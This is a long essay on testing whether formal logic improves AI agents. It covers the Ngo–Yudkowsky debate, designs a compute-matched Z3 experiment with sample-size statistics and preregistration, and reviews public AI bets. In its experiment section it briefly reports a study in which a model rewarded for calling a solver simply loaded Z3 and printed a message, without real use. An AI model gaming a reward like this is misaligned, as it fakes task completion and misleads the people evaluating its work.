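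In September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky debated what we can ask of a general theory, in this case expected utility theory. The theory says that a rational agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. A 90% chance of delivering a crate worth 10 (a total of 9) beats a 50% chance of delivering one worth 16 (a total of 8). Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to solve many novel problems will plan roughly this way, and his warnings about AI rest partly on that claim. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted.

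Yudkowsky replied that a deep theory's predictions mostly coincide with things people already know. Evolutionary theory predicts that people enjoy sex, but this impresses nobody. Expected utility theory predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way around it. In a later note included in the transcript, he described these as "Not advance predictions, but predictions nonetheless."

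Ngo wasn't satisfied, because people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen. He considered advance predictions almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky objected that some theories explain the past better than others if people derive the consequences correctly. Ngo agreed, but said they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived them correctly.

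Yudkowsky asked Ngo whether numbers, addition, probability, and the idea of a valid step in logic were deep theories. Ngo said that the first three were and that all three had led to successful new predictions, but he didn't comment on logic. When Yudkowsky asked for an example from probability, Ngo named applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky thought that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction, which seemed too easy.

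Ngo and Yudkowsky continued in the comments, which Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce in part. Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was judging scientific theories and mathematical ideas by the same standard. Newton's theory of gravity led to the discovery of Neptune, but nobody expects probability theory to lead to the discovery of a planet. Yudkowsky thought we should ask of a mathematical idea how we know that some real thing resembles it. Ngo answered that an idea has to be clear enough for that question to make sense. He wanted advance predictions because, like the bets he asks people to make, they help him "distinguish crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

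In another comment, Ngo wrote that if we accept a deep theory linking AI to evolution without a compelling explanation, we will also have to accept many others, including ones linking AI to capitalism and to symbolic logic. He thought each of these was a useful way to look at AI, but that Yudkowsky's conclusions required something much more fundamental.

First-order logic itself is as clear as Ngo demands. It defines exactly what follows from what, and no experiment with robots could refute that definition. But the definition doesn't imply that a robot will deliver more crates if it reasons in valid steps. That prediction is a claim about the world, as Newton's was, so it needs the same kind of evidence.

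### Excuses, and other things that happen first

One reader of the debate showed how to test expected utility theory. A bacterium shouldn't waste energy turning substance A into B and then back into A. More generally, we should be able to assign a value to each substance so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The reader hadn't seen any data on this. If a cell broke the pattern, they expected biologists to find a useful purpose the model had left out. If biologists looked and found none, that would count heavily against the theory.

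This second prediction matters because it limits how each side can explain away contrary results. Supporters can blame the translation into logic when a solver doesn't help, and sceptics can say that a network that reasons badly was too small or had too little training. These explanations are often correct, as the mistranslated constraints in GPT-5's programs show, but people can also test them. If the translation was to blame, a correct translation should produce the gain, and supporters who blame the translation but reject this test are no longer making a prediction.

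A theory can also be right and still give a bad forecast. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI could become far more capable by improving itself. He hadn't foreseen how much progress researchers would make first by using far more computing power. He maintained that his arguments about self-improvement weren't false, but that "other things were also true and those things happened first". A forecast about formal logic could fail in the same way. Formal reasoning might make agents much better at long plans, but longer chains of thought might do so first and leave little for formal reasoning to add.

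Ngo drew the stricter lesson that a forecast based on a theory also assumes that nothing else will make the theory less relevant. If that assumption is wrong, so is the argument for the forecast. This seems right to the extent that people use the argument to predict gains. Someone who says that logic will make agents much more capable has to defend a view about what training will achieve without it.

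Ngo's own forecasts are not always more exact. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* argues that humans benefited enormously from a culture that accumulates knowledge, which earlier apes mostly lacked. AI systems train on human language from the start, so he doesn't expect culture to bring later systems "large gains". A sceptic could make the same argument about logic, since the training text contains many proofs. That is a good reason to expect a strong baseline, but it doesn't define "large" any more precisely than supporters do.

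Evidence can count against a theory even when the theory is vague. Ngo and Yudkowsky later discussed GPT-3, a language model from 2020 whose abilities Ngo described as shallow pattern-memorisation. Yudkowsky granted that it was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's and against his own. But neither had written down beforehand how much such a model should count, so Yudkowsky could decide how much to concede.

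Some people also have a reason to stay vague. Yudkowsky said that anyone who knew which breakthrough might lead to human-level AI should tell very few people. This advice makes sense for someone who fears human-level AI, and it would apply to a person who had found a way to get huge gains from logic. But outsiders can't tell whether someone who stays vague is hiding a theory or doesn't have one.

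### Does a coding agent confirm the neurosymbolic view?

Yudkowsky complains that people use the same abstract description for different things without noticing, and this applies to the argument over labels. In his example, someone promises an AI that "just helps humans". They picture it designing molecular machines when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is.

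The meaning of "adding logic" can shift in the same way. A supporter may picture agents checking Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean when asked how much it helps, but a call to Z3 when asked whether anyone can do it cheaply in a warehouse. The sceptics' claim that "the learner will acquire whatever reasoning it needs" may likewise mean that the network will reason well by itself, or that it will download a solver.

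So does a language model that runs code, or one that has trained with Lean as its judge, confirm the neurosymbolic view?

The case for calling these systems neurosymbolic is that advocates said networks would need exact symbolic procedures to be reliable, and developers have now supplied them. A model that runs a Python program to add up a column of figures gets its accuracy from the program. A model trained using Lean to check its proofs gets some of its skill from a program that applies the rules of logic exactly. On this view, Marcus was right to call Claude Code neurosymbolic, even though developers rarely use the word.

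The argument against counting these systems as neurosymbolic is that they are what believers in learning wanted. The network still chooses what to do, and Python is a tool in its environment. Few believers in learning said that an agent should do without tools. A model trained with Lean may contain no explicit rules, even though Lean checked its proofs during training. And if every network that runs code is neurosymbolic, the label covers almost all current agents, including those whose builders reject the neurosymbolic view, so we can't use their success to decide who was right.

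The arguments for adding formal logic to learning agents convincingly support the modest claim that exact programs make networks more useful. They give much weaker support to the claim that agents need explicit symbols in their internal design, and almost none to claims about first-order logic in particular. Training with Lean does support using logic as a checker, but only to the extent that the same training without Lean would have worked less well. Even if Marcus's premise about the weaknesses of networks is entirely correct, it doesn't settle any of these points.

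Even people who like the idea are unsure what counts as neurosymbolic computation. In *An AI Called Winter*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) asks whether Winter, a language-model agent that posts on the social network Bluesky, may be the first real example, though Kimura and colleagues had used the term in the title of their work on text games years before. After getting into trouble with automatic moderation for posting too much, Winter wrote rules for itself in Datalog, a simple logic language, and apparently now runs them before every post. Quinn Wilton, who looks after Winter, encouraged it to use Datalog but left most of the design to it.

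Lemmer-Webber worried that the rules might not affect what Winter did. She compared Winter to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof but was responding to people's body language. At her suggestion, Winter wrote a post that considered, for each example, whether it would have done the same without the query. The answer was mixed. A search for interests that its contacts shared turned up connections it would otherwise have missed. In another case, Winter had made only three of the four replies the rules allowed, but going through the check still changed its behaviour by making it reconsider the next one.

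This is weak evidence, because it is the agent's own account and language models can be wrong about why they did something. But asking whether the agent would have acted differently is much more useful than asking whether it is "neurosymbolic", since people who disagree about the word could still agree on the answer. Winter also shows how the two sides can stop disagreeing without noticing. A learning system adopted logic because it was useful, as the sceptics expect, and its logic component then had some effect, as the supporters expect. To disagree about a case like this, the two sides would have to specify who supplies the logic.

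### Working from a vague claim

Vague claims about logic have still led to useful research. Christiano saw no need to define his standards completely, because a better algorithm would be an improvement either way. He wanted to identify something nobody knew how to do, and while working on it he found a specific obstacle, the challenger that collects rewards for irrelevant questions. Demski's idea about invented puzzles prompted Kosoy to sketch her robot with a computer attached and the kind of guarantee it should satisfy.

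Kosoy doubts that agents need logic, but she said that logical induction influenced her to work with hypotheses that describe only part of the world. She didn't think that logic was the important part. Demski valued logical induction because it helped him understand how mathematicians can reasonably believe a conjecture before anyone proves it. He considered that worth knowing whether or not it helps an agent collect more reward.

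Yudkowsky compares this kind of work to being lost in a forest. A person can try to work out which way is north without a tested theory of forests, but they shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map. Similarly, a researcher who suspects that logic matters has good enough reason to build a prototype, but not to tell a company that its agents will fail without formal logic.

Even someone with a vague theory can be expected to give numbers. Yudkowsky himself points out that good political forecasters make well-calibrated predictions about very murky questions, often without a clearly stated theory. A supporter of adding logic could likewise predict a 60% chance of a ten-point gain on a particular test, and learn something if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

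Without such numbers, a research group can't tell when to stop. Suppose it spends two years on a logic module and gains three points. The claim that logic gives large gains could still be true for another logic, another place to put it, or another set of tasks, and testing each can take two more years. The claim also doesn't help the group decide whether spending the same money on training would have produced a larger gain.

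Exact predictions about logic have a drawback too, because they can fail on details that nobody cares about. Someone who predicts a gain of at least ten points and sees a gain of nine was wrong, but has little reason to change their mind about logic. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described a similar problem when he told Yudkowsky that simple concrete stories about the future seem wrong to him and complicated ones don't sound plausible.

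## Designing an experiment that isolates the effect of logic

Suppose a company wants to know whether the logic solver Z3 would improve the agent that plans its warehouse deliveries. Comparing the agent's scores with and without Z3 would not isolate the effect of logic, because an agent that uses Z3 also writes programs, reads error messages and tries again. The extra computation or the ability to run code could raise its score even if logic contributed nothing.

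### Five versions of one agent

The company can separate these causes by running the same model on the same tasks in five conditions. The scores here are invented.

| Condition | What the agent has | Limit per task | Tasks solved | Gain over the row above | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Its usual chain of thought | 2 cents | 62% | – | – |
| More thinking | The same, with a larger budget | 6 cents | 70% | 8 points | Extra computation |
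| Code | A Python interpreter without logic libraries | 6 cents | 80% | 10 points | Running programs |
| Solver | The interpreter and Z3 | 6 cents | 85% | 5 points | A ready-made logic solver |
| Perfect translation | The interpreter, Z3 and correct formulas for each task | 6 cents | 93% | 8 points | The cost of translation errors |

A company that compared only the solver version with the agent alone would credit logic with 23 points, although 18 of those points come from extra computation and code.

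The order of the rows affects how much the solver seems to add, because code and solvers can solve some of the same problems. If the agent had received Z3 without a general interpreter, it might have scored 82%, and the solver would have seemed to add 12 points. Most agents can already run code, so the five-point figure is usually more useful to someone deciding whether to install a solver.

### Keeping everything else equal

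The last four conditions are compute-matched, meaning every version has the same compute budget. The six cents pay for both the model's tokens and the processor time of any programs it runs.

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a coding agent did better at a set of puzzle games when the code around it made it stop and report difficulties, but it also used more computation, which may explain some of the improvement. Success can also increase computation, because an agent that reaches a new level keeps playing. The company should therefore give every version the same computation limit, without trying to equalise how much each one uses.

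The version without tools also has to use its larger budget well. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) tested models on 216 programming-contest problems and found that several independent attempts at a problem worked better than agent-style reasoning on the same budget. A baseline that only writes a longer chain of thought may therefore be too weak. The company could also try three separate attempts with a majority vote, and keep whichever method does better on practice tasks.

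The cost of building any special solver for these tasks counts too. In *ReaComp* (2026), coding agents wrote such solvers for about $0.30 to $1.34 in tokens each. The most expensive one would add about 0.13 cents per task if it were used on 1,000 tasks, but 13 cents per task if it were used on only ten, which is more than twice the whole budget.

The experiment needs the code condition because programs can solve many benchmark tasks directly, as *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) points out. Without this condition, the company would credit the solver for puzzles that a few lines of Python can solve by trying every arrangement. But the agent might also build its own solver. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a solver of the same type as Z3 from scratch. That solver solved nearly as many test problems as Z3, although it handled only one kind of formula. The company should block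 the internet, delete the agent's files between tasks, and check its programs for home-made solvers.

In the solver condition, the company has to check that the agent really uses Z3. *SAT-RL* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for calling a solver and for writing correct formulas. When the researchers removed the second reward, the model sometimes just loaded Z3 and printed a message saying so. The company should record such empty calls but keep every task in the main comparison, because the tasks on which the agent uses Z3 properly may be the easier ones. It also needs a rule for tasks on which Z3 returns "unknown" or an error. The simplest rule is to grade the agent's final answer, regardless of how the agent reached it.

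Perfect translations are hard to get. According to *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), models may even add a premise that isn't in the text. People have to read the formulas, because another model can't be trusted to catch these mistakes and a right answer from the solver doesn't prove that the translation is right. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports a manual check in which only 67% of a system's translations were correct, far from the figure a language-model judge had given. *LOGICPO* (2025) describes partly wrong translations of "either … or" sentences that still led to the correct label.

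### Choosing the tasks

The tasks must leave room for improvement. Puzzles of adjustable size, such as zebra puzzles, let the company choose a difficulty at which the code version solves perhaps 50 to 80%. The company should choose the size using only that version's score, because choosing the size with the biggest gap between the code and solver versions would bias the test toward finding a difference.

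The agent must not have seen the answers. Public benchmark questions may be in its training data, and an agent with web access can look up the answers. The company can prevent both by writing new delivery problems after the model has finished training and keeping them offline.

Some tasks should be ordinary messages, written by people who don't know that the test involves a solver. To follow "Don't send the vases out with the new driver again", the agent has to find out who the new driver is and which crates hold vases. A test of only tidy constraints would favour the solver, which did badly on EntailmentBank's less tidy questions.

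The company should also hold back a set of larger problems until development is finished. If it develops the agents on orders of up to ten crates, it can test them on orders of 30, or on deductions twice as long. This shows whether the solver's lead grows as the search gets bigger. The company should report the result for each set separately, because averaging a ten-point gain on large orders with no gain on messages would misstate both.

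### How many tasks it takes

A small test could easily miss a rise from 80% to 85%, or show one by luck. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level). They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they care about (the power). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of tasks. For two independent groups of tasks, each marked right or wrong, it becomes

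n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of tasks in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square brackets contain the amount by which results vary from task to task. For 80% and 85%,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 902

so the company needs about 900 tasks for each agent. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many, because the formula squares the difference.

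Running both agents on the same tasks reduces the number. Tasks that both agents solve, or that neither solves, give no information about which agent is better. If b is the share of tasks that only the solver version solves, and c is the share that only the code version solves, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)²

| Only the solver version succeeds | Only the code version succeeds | Tasks needed |
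|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12% | 902 |
| 10% | 5% | 463 |
| 7% | 2% | 274 |

In the first row, one agent's success on a task is unrelated to the other's. Even then, the company can test both agents on the same 902 tasks instead of writing 1,804. In practice, two versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks, which makes the lower rows more likely.

With 463 tasks, the company would expect about 46 that only the solver version solves and 23 that only the code version solves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired results like these. The test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each of the 69 tasks were equally likely to be solved by either version. It would occur less than 1% of the time.

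Repeating each task also helps, because a model may solve it on one attempt and fail on the next. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More repetitions would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

Related tasks give less information than the same number of independent tasks. Miller describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the correct margin of error is three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. The test is therefore only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The company would have the same problem if it wrote 900 tasks about 30 warehouses.

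The five conditions also allow ten comparisons. If these were independent and the company tested each at the 5% level, it would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public ranking of models with a correction for this problem and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. The company can name one comparison in advance as the main one, in this case solver against code.

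### Converting points into training computation

A five-point improvement on a delivery test is hard to compare with a five-point improvement on a mathematics test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers measure the score of a model trained with computation C and given the enhancement, then estimate C′, the training computation a model would need to reach that score without the enhancement. The gain is C′ ÷ C.

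Suppose the company tests larger models from the same family with code but no solver. The original model solves 80% of the tasks. A model trained with twice as much computation as the original solves 82.5%, and one trained with four times as much as the original solves 85%. The original model also solves 85% when it has the solver, so the solver's compute-equivalent gain is 4.

This figure depends heavily on the baseline. If the agent alone starts at 62% and gains five points with each doubling, it needs 4.6 doublings to reach 85%, a gain of about 24-fold. The figure is also uncertain. With 463 paired tasks, a measured improvement of five points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 8.5 points, so the gain over the code version could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 11-fold.

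Davidson and colleagues worked from published results. One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model that other researchers had trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. On tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so Davidson and colleagues put Toolformer's gain at more than 20. On question answering, they could only show that it beat a model trained with seven times as much computation.

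A gain of 20 doesn't make a model as useful as one with 20 times the training, because more training tends to improve a model at almost everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The unit also leaves out running costs, and some of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied made those at least 100 times higher. The company should therefore report the gain alongside the compute-matched comparison.

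*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) later applied the idea to regulation. Rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation could include a safety margin, in the same unit, for improvements made after training. Researchers also use a similar ratio to compare optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that the method that does worse in such a comparison may not have been tuned.

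### Tuning both sides

A team that believes in solvers may spend much more time on the solver version's prompts than on the code version's. Uneven tuning can have a large effect, since a single worked example raised GPT-4o's score with Python on hard zebra puzzles by 36 points. In *From 80x to 385x* (2026), a programmer tuned a search routine for graphics cards, then gave the rival routine every improvement that applied to it, which made the rival two to three times faster. The new routine was still faster, and the fairer comparison made that result much more convincing.

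Tuning both versions equally may matter even more than keeping the test questions out of tuning. Textbooks forbid tuning a model's settings on the test questions because this inflates its score. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned every model they compared this way, and the ranking stayed essentially the same. They don't recommend the practice. The company should tune both versions on separate practice tasks, with the same number of hours and prompt variants for each.

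### Registering the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. Psychologists adopted it after many of their findings failed to replicate. In one large replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments with AI agents need preregistration too, because running another version takes only seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test of whether an irrelevant number pulls a language model's estimates towards it. Depending on the model, the prompt and other reasonable choices, the estimates moved strongly towards the number, did not move, or moved away from it. A researcher who reported only one version could have reached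 any of these conclusions.

He and Wang's results show that a single design choice can reverse a comparison between a solver and a chain of thought. On the large-number arithmetic problems, GPT-4o scored 69% without Prolog. With Prolog, it scored 71% when it had ten chances to produce a program that ran, but only 49% when it had one. The company's plan should therefore state the number of attempts, as well as the exact model version, the full prompts, the budget, the treatment of failed runs, and the smallest gain that counts. Vaccaro would also want the plan to list the prompts and models that the company tried beforehand.

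Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered an experiment with a similar design. It compared three kinds of harness, the code around the model, on the same 139 questions with each of five models. The first was a simple loop of thinking and acting, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a whole plan before acting. Starace had registered the prediction that the choice of harness would matter less for stronger models, so nobody could later claim to have expected a different result. The largest gap between harnesses, 28 points, was for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, on the harder questions, contrary to the prediction.

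The plan didn't prevent every problem. The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that a software fault ruined, and counting them as failures halves it to 14. The plan required identical tools, but the simple loop had a web browser while the other two had a search tool, which may explain some of the gap. The answers to the questions were public, and Starace never ran the planned test on questions with hidden answers. Starace reported all these departures from the plan.

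### Designing the test with an opponent

The losing side may still reject a registered test. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2024) observes that people in divided fields often object that their opponents ran the wrong experiment or left out an important control. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design the test together and have to raise these objections beforehand. A supporter of logic could tune the solver version and a sceptic the code version, and both would sign the same plan. They might also discover that they disagreed only because they were using the same words for different things, which *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) gives as the cause of some scientific conflicts.

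*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration in 2023 between 11 people who were worried that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 and 11 sceptics. The median estimate in the worried group fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best, about whether AI systems would pass certain tests of autonomy, was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

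Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they didn't fail for lack of understanding. An earlier forecasting tournament had ended in much the same way. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

The two sides of a collaboration in psychology disagreed about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display by more when that group is also a minority where they live. Two jointly designed, preregistered experiments found that they do, and the two sides' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The question of what a solver adds to an agent is much more like theirs, which an experiment could answer directly, than like a question about the year 2100, which nobody can yet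 observe.

### If the solver adds nothing

Suppose the solver version beats the code version by one point on 463 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points, so the result is consistent with no gain or with a gain of four points. To conclude that the solver adds practically nothing, the company has to decide in advance which gains are too small to matter, such as those under two points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a two-point limit, this takes about 1,440 tasks even if the measured gain is exactly zero.

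*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two further checks for experiments of this kind. The first compares two sets of results from the same model, which should show no difference. The second is a positive control, a case with a known effect that the experiment should detect. The company could use puzzles that Z3 is known to solve and the code version is known to fail. If the solver version doesn't do better on these, the problem is probably in the prompts or the connection to Z3.

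The perfect-translation condition tests whether translation errors explain a null result. If correct formulas don't improve performance either, a lack of exact inference wasn't limiting the agent on these tasks.

Either way, the finding would cover only one model, one budget and one set of tasks. The company still wouldn't know whether training on logic problems or using a checker like Lean helps. And if the code version did well by writing its own search programs, a null result would only show that a ready-made solver adds little to an agent that can write a substitute.

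## Turning the disagreement into a bet

Even an experiment that both sides helped design teaches them little if neither has said what result to expect. A bet requires them to specify an event, a date, each side's probability for the event, and a rule for deciding whether it happened. The two probabilities determine how much the result should change anyone's mind.

Three public bets come close to the dispute over logic, though none of them tests it.

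### Looking for something to bet on

In autumn 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected fairly steady progress in any field where many people work hard, while Yudkowsky thought big jumps were more likely. That November Christiano told Yudkowsky he was "willing to bet about any event you want to name", and suggested language-model benchmarks, computer vision, industrial robots and translation. Yudkowsky couldn't think of an event on which Christiano's view implied a strong opinion, and admitted that his own view had the same problem.

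Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet about machine translation. Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine. Christiano's middle forecast was a system about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing out what they hear. Yudkowsky replied that the market for such systems would be competitive and not very profitable. Christiano expected little revenue too, so they had nothing to bet on.

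In an exchange with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, suggested betting on how many of a set of benchmarks would improve faster than their past trend. Yudkowsky predicted that the attempt would fail because he and Christiano would both look up the trends and forecast that they would continue. He also expected developers to tune their systems to the benchmarks, so the trends would continue but would not measure the kind of intelligence he cared about.

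Christiano also gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky thought such growth less likely, but he could win the bet early only once such growth had become impossible, which he thought might be just before AI ended the world.

### Gold at the Olympiad

They did disagree about the Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano (2022) sets out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They staked credibility rather than money on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, within the time that human contestants get. Christiano put the chance below 8%. Yudkowsky, who had seen a public forecast of about 8%, said at least 16%, and Christiano later treated this as exactly 16%.

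To see what each result is worth, we divide the probability one forecaster gave it by the probability the other gave it. This is the likelihood ratio:

- If an AI wins gold: 16% ÷ 8% = 2, in Yudkowsky's favour.
- If no AI wins gold: 92% ÷ 84% ≈ 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

Suppose an observer initially trusts both men equally. After a gold medal, the observer should give 2 to 1 odds (67%) that Yudkowsky is the better guide. Without one, the probability that Christiano is the better guide rises only from 50% to 52%. To reach 10 to 1 odds from bets like this, Yudkowsky would need four independent wins and Christiano would need 26.

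Even a ratio of 2 may be too high. A reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, so the bet compared a few hours of thought rather than two worldviews. Christiano largely agreed. He first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate within a week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

Before the result, he added more detailed rules to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on Manifold, where people bet with play money. The AI could write its proofs in a formal language or in ordinary prose. It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems and got no partial credit. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report only the one that won gold.

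When OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, Christiano confirmed that the event had happened. Yudkowsky had won.

### Did the bet test logic?

The bet didn't test whether formal reasoning makes systems more capable, because a system that proved everything in Lean and one that never used Lean would both have counted. The two men didn't disagree about logic either. Christiano wrote that they were both optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and that the bet had little bearing on "deep facts about intelligence".

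He had mainly worried that a fairly traditional theorem prover would win gold, probably in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for the medal. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. If he and Yudkowsky had given separate probabilities for "gold with a formal prover" and "gold without one", we would have learned something about the dispute over logic from the same medals.

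The bet took its time limit from the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier project whose proposed rules were much more formal. Those rules required every proof to pass Lean's check within ten minutes and the AI's code to be public before the contest. Yudkowsky dropped the public-code requirement as soon as he noticed it, because it could cause a correct forecast about AI's abilities to be judged wrong. In July 2025, members of the Lean community (2025) agreed that nobody had met the Grand Challenge's conditions, because the winning systems didn't use Lean and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results.

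That difference in wording could decide who got paid. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a market with about $1 million in trades, was also a bet on whether an AI would win gold, but its listed sources for the answer were the Grand Challenge and a separate prize. In late trades, a "yes" share cost 0.1 cent and a "no" share 99.9 cents.

### Forecasts about formal and informal proof

In January 2023, Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, told the Lean community (2023) that he had once been 99% sure the first computer solutions to the Grand Challenge would be formal. He had lowered this to 80% after seeing Minerva, a Google language model that solves mathematics problems in ordinary prose.

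If "first solutions" means a gold medal, Rute was wrong, because informal proofs earned one first. His 80% forecast left a 20% chance of that outcome, so he loses by 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 to 1 to someone who had said 50%. His earlier 99% would have lost by 50 to 1, so changing his mind saved him a lot of credibility. But Rute was right if "first solutions" means solutions to individual Olympiad problems, since AlphaProof had already solved some formally in 2024 on the way to a silver-medal score. Nobody was betting against him, so nobody made him specify which he meant.

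The Grand Challenge had faded by then. Kevin Buzzard told the Lean community in 2024 that Daniel Selsam, who was driving it, lost interest after becoming convinced that informal proof was the way forward.

Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have human-level AI by the end of 2025. He defined this as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does. *2025 in AI predictions* judges the forecast false. The definition is concrete, but it specifies what the algorithm must be able to prove, not how it must work, so a pure neural network could have won him the bet.

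### Marcus against Brundage

Marcus has a bet running with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; master a new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
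| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges with broad discretion decides the outcome. Using a separate, unrelated system for each task wouldn't count. Each task should be feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

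At these odds, Brundage must be at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to expect to break even. Marcus can expect to come out ahead if he thinks he has more than a 9% chance, so we learn almost nothing about his forecast from his acceptance, and both men warn readers not to infer it from the odds. Without a probability from Marcus, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. They have also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity.

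Brundage can miss two tasks and still win. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, he needs all the other eight. If each of those had an independent 90% chance of success, he would get all eight only 43% of the time.

The bet was still open in late 2026. In September, Marcus (2026) maintained in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that machines still make things up and that the best human writers can do what machines can't. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* reports that forecasters gave him an 83% chance of winning in early 2025, but that was before most of the relevant progress. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations might persuade the judges on discoveries, if they count mathematics as science.

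The task about proofs is the only one that involves formal logic. It originally covered arbitrary proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers that rely mostly on mathematics already in formal libraries, and the AI has to get all 20 right. Anthropic's formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests this is now achievable, though that was a single famous proof and the task covers 20 papers from different fields.

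Even a clear result would not settle the dispute over logic, because the bet allows any kind of AI and Marcus already calls Claude Code neurosymbolic. If coding agents with solvers and proof assistants complete eight tasks, he will lose the bet but can still say that their success confirms his theory.

### A lock that nobody can pick

A wager from 2024 concerns formal methods more directly. Some researchers want AI systems to formally prove that their actions are safe before being allowed to act. One proposed demonstration was a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. The proof would show that no possible movement of the parts could open the lock without the right key. Someone would first have to express the relevant physics in a formal language, and a language model might then design the lock and write the proof.

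Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author a paper on this approach, offered odds of up to 10 to 1 that it wouldn't happen, with up to $10,000 of his own money. Ben Goldhaber, one of the paper's authors, took him up on it. They worked out these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a verified design and built at least three matching locks. With only one lock, a single bent part could end the test.
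- Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed. If one succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it's unclear whether anyone built the locks, each gives half his stake to charity.
- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock can study it beforehand.
- An arbiter from the team that runs the forum LessWrong settles disputes.

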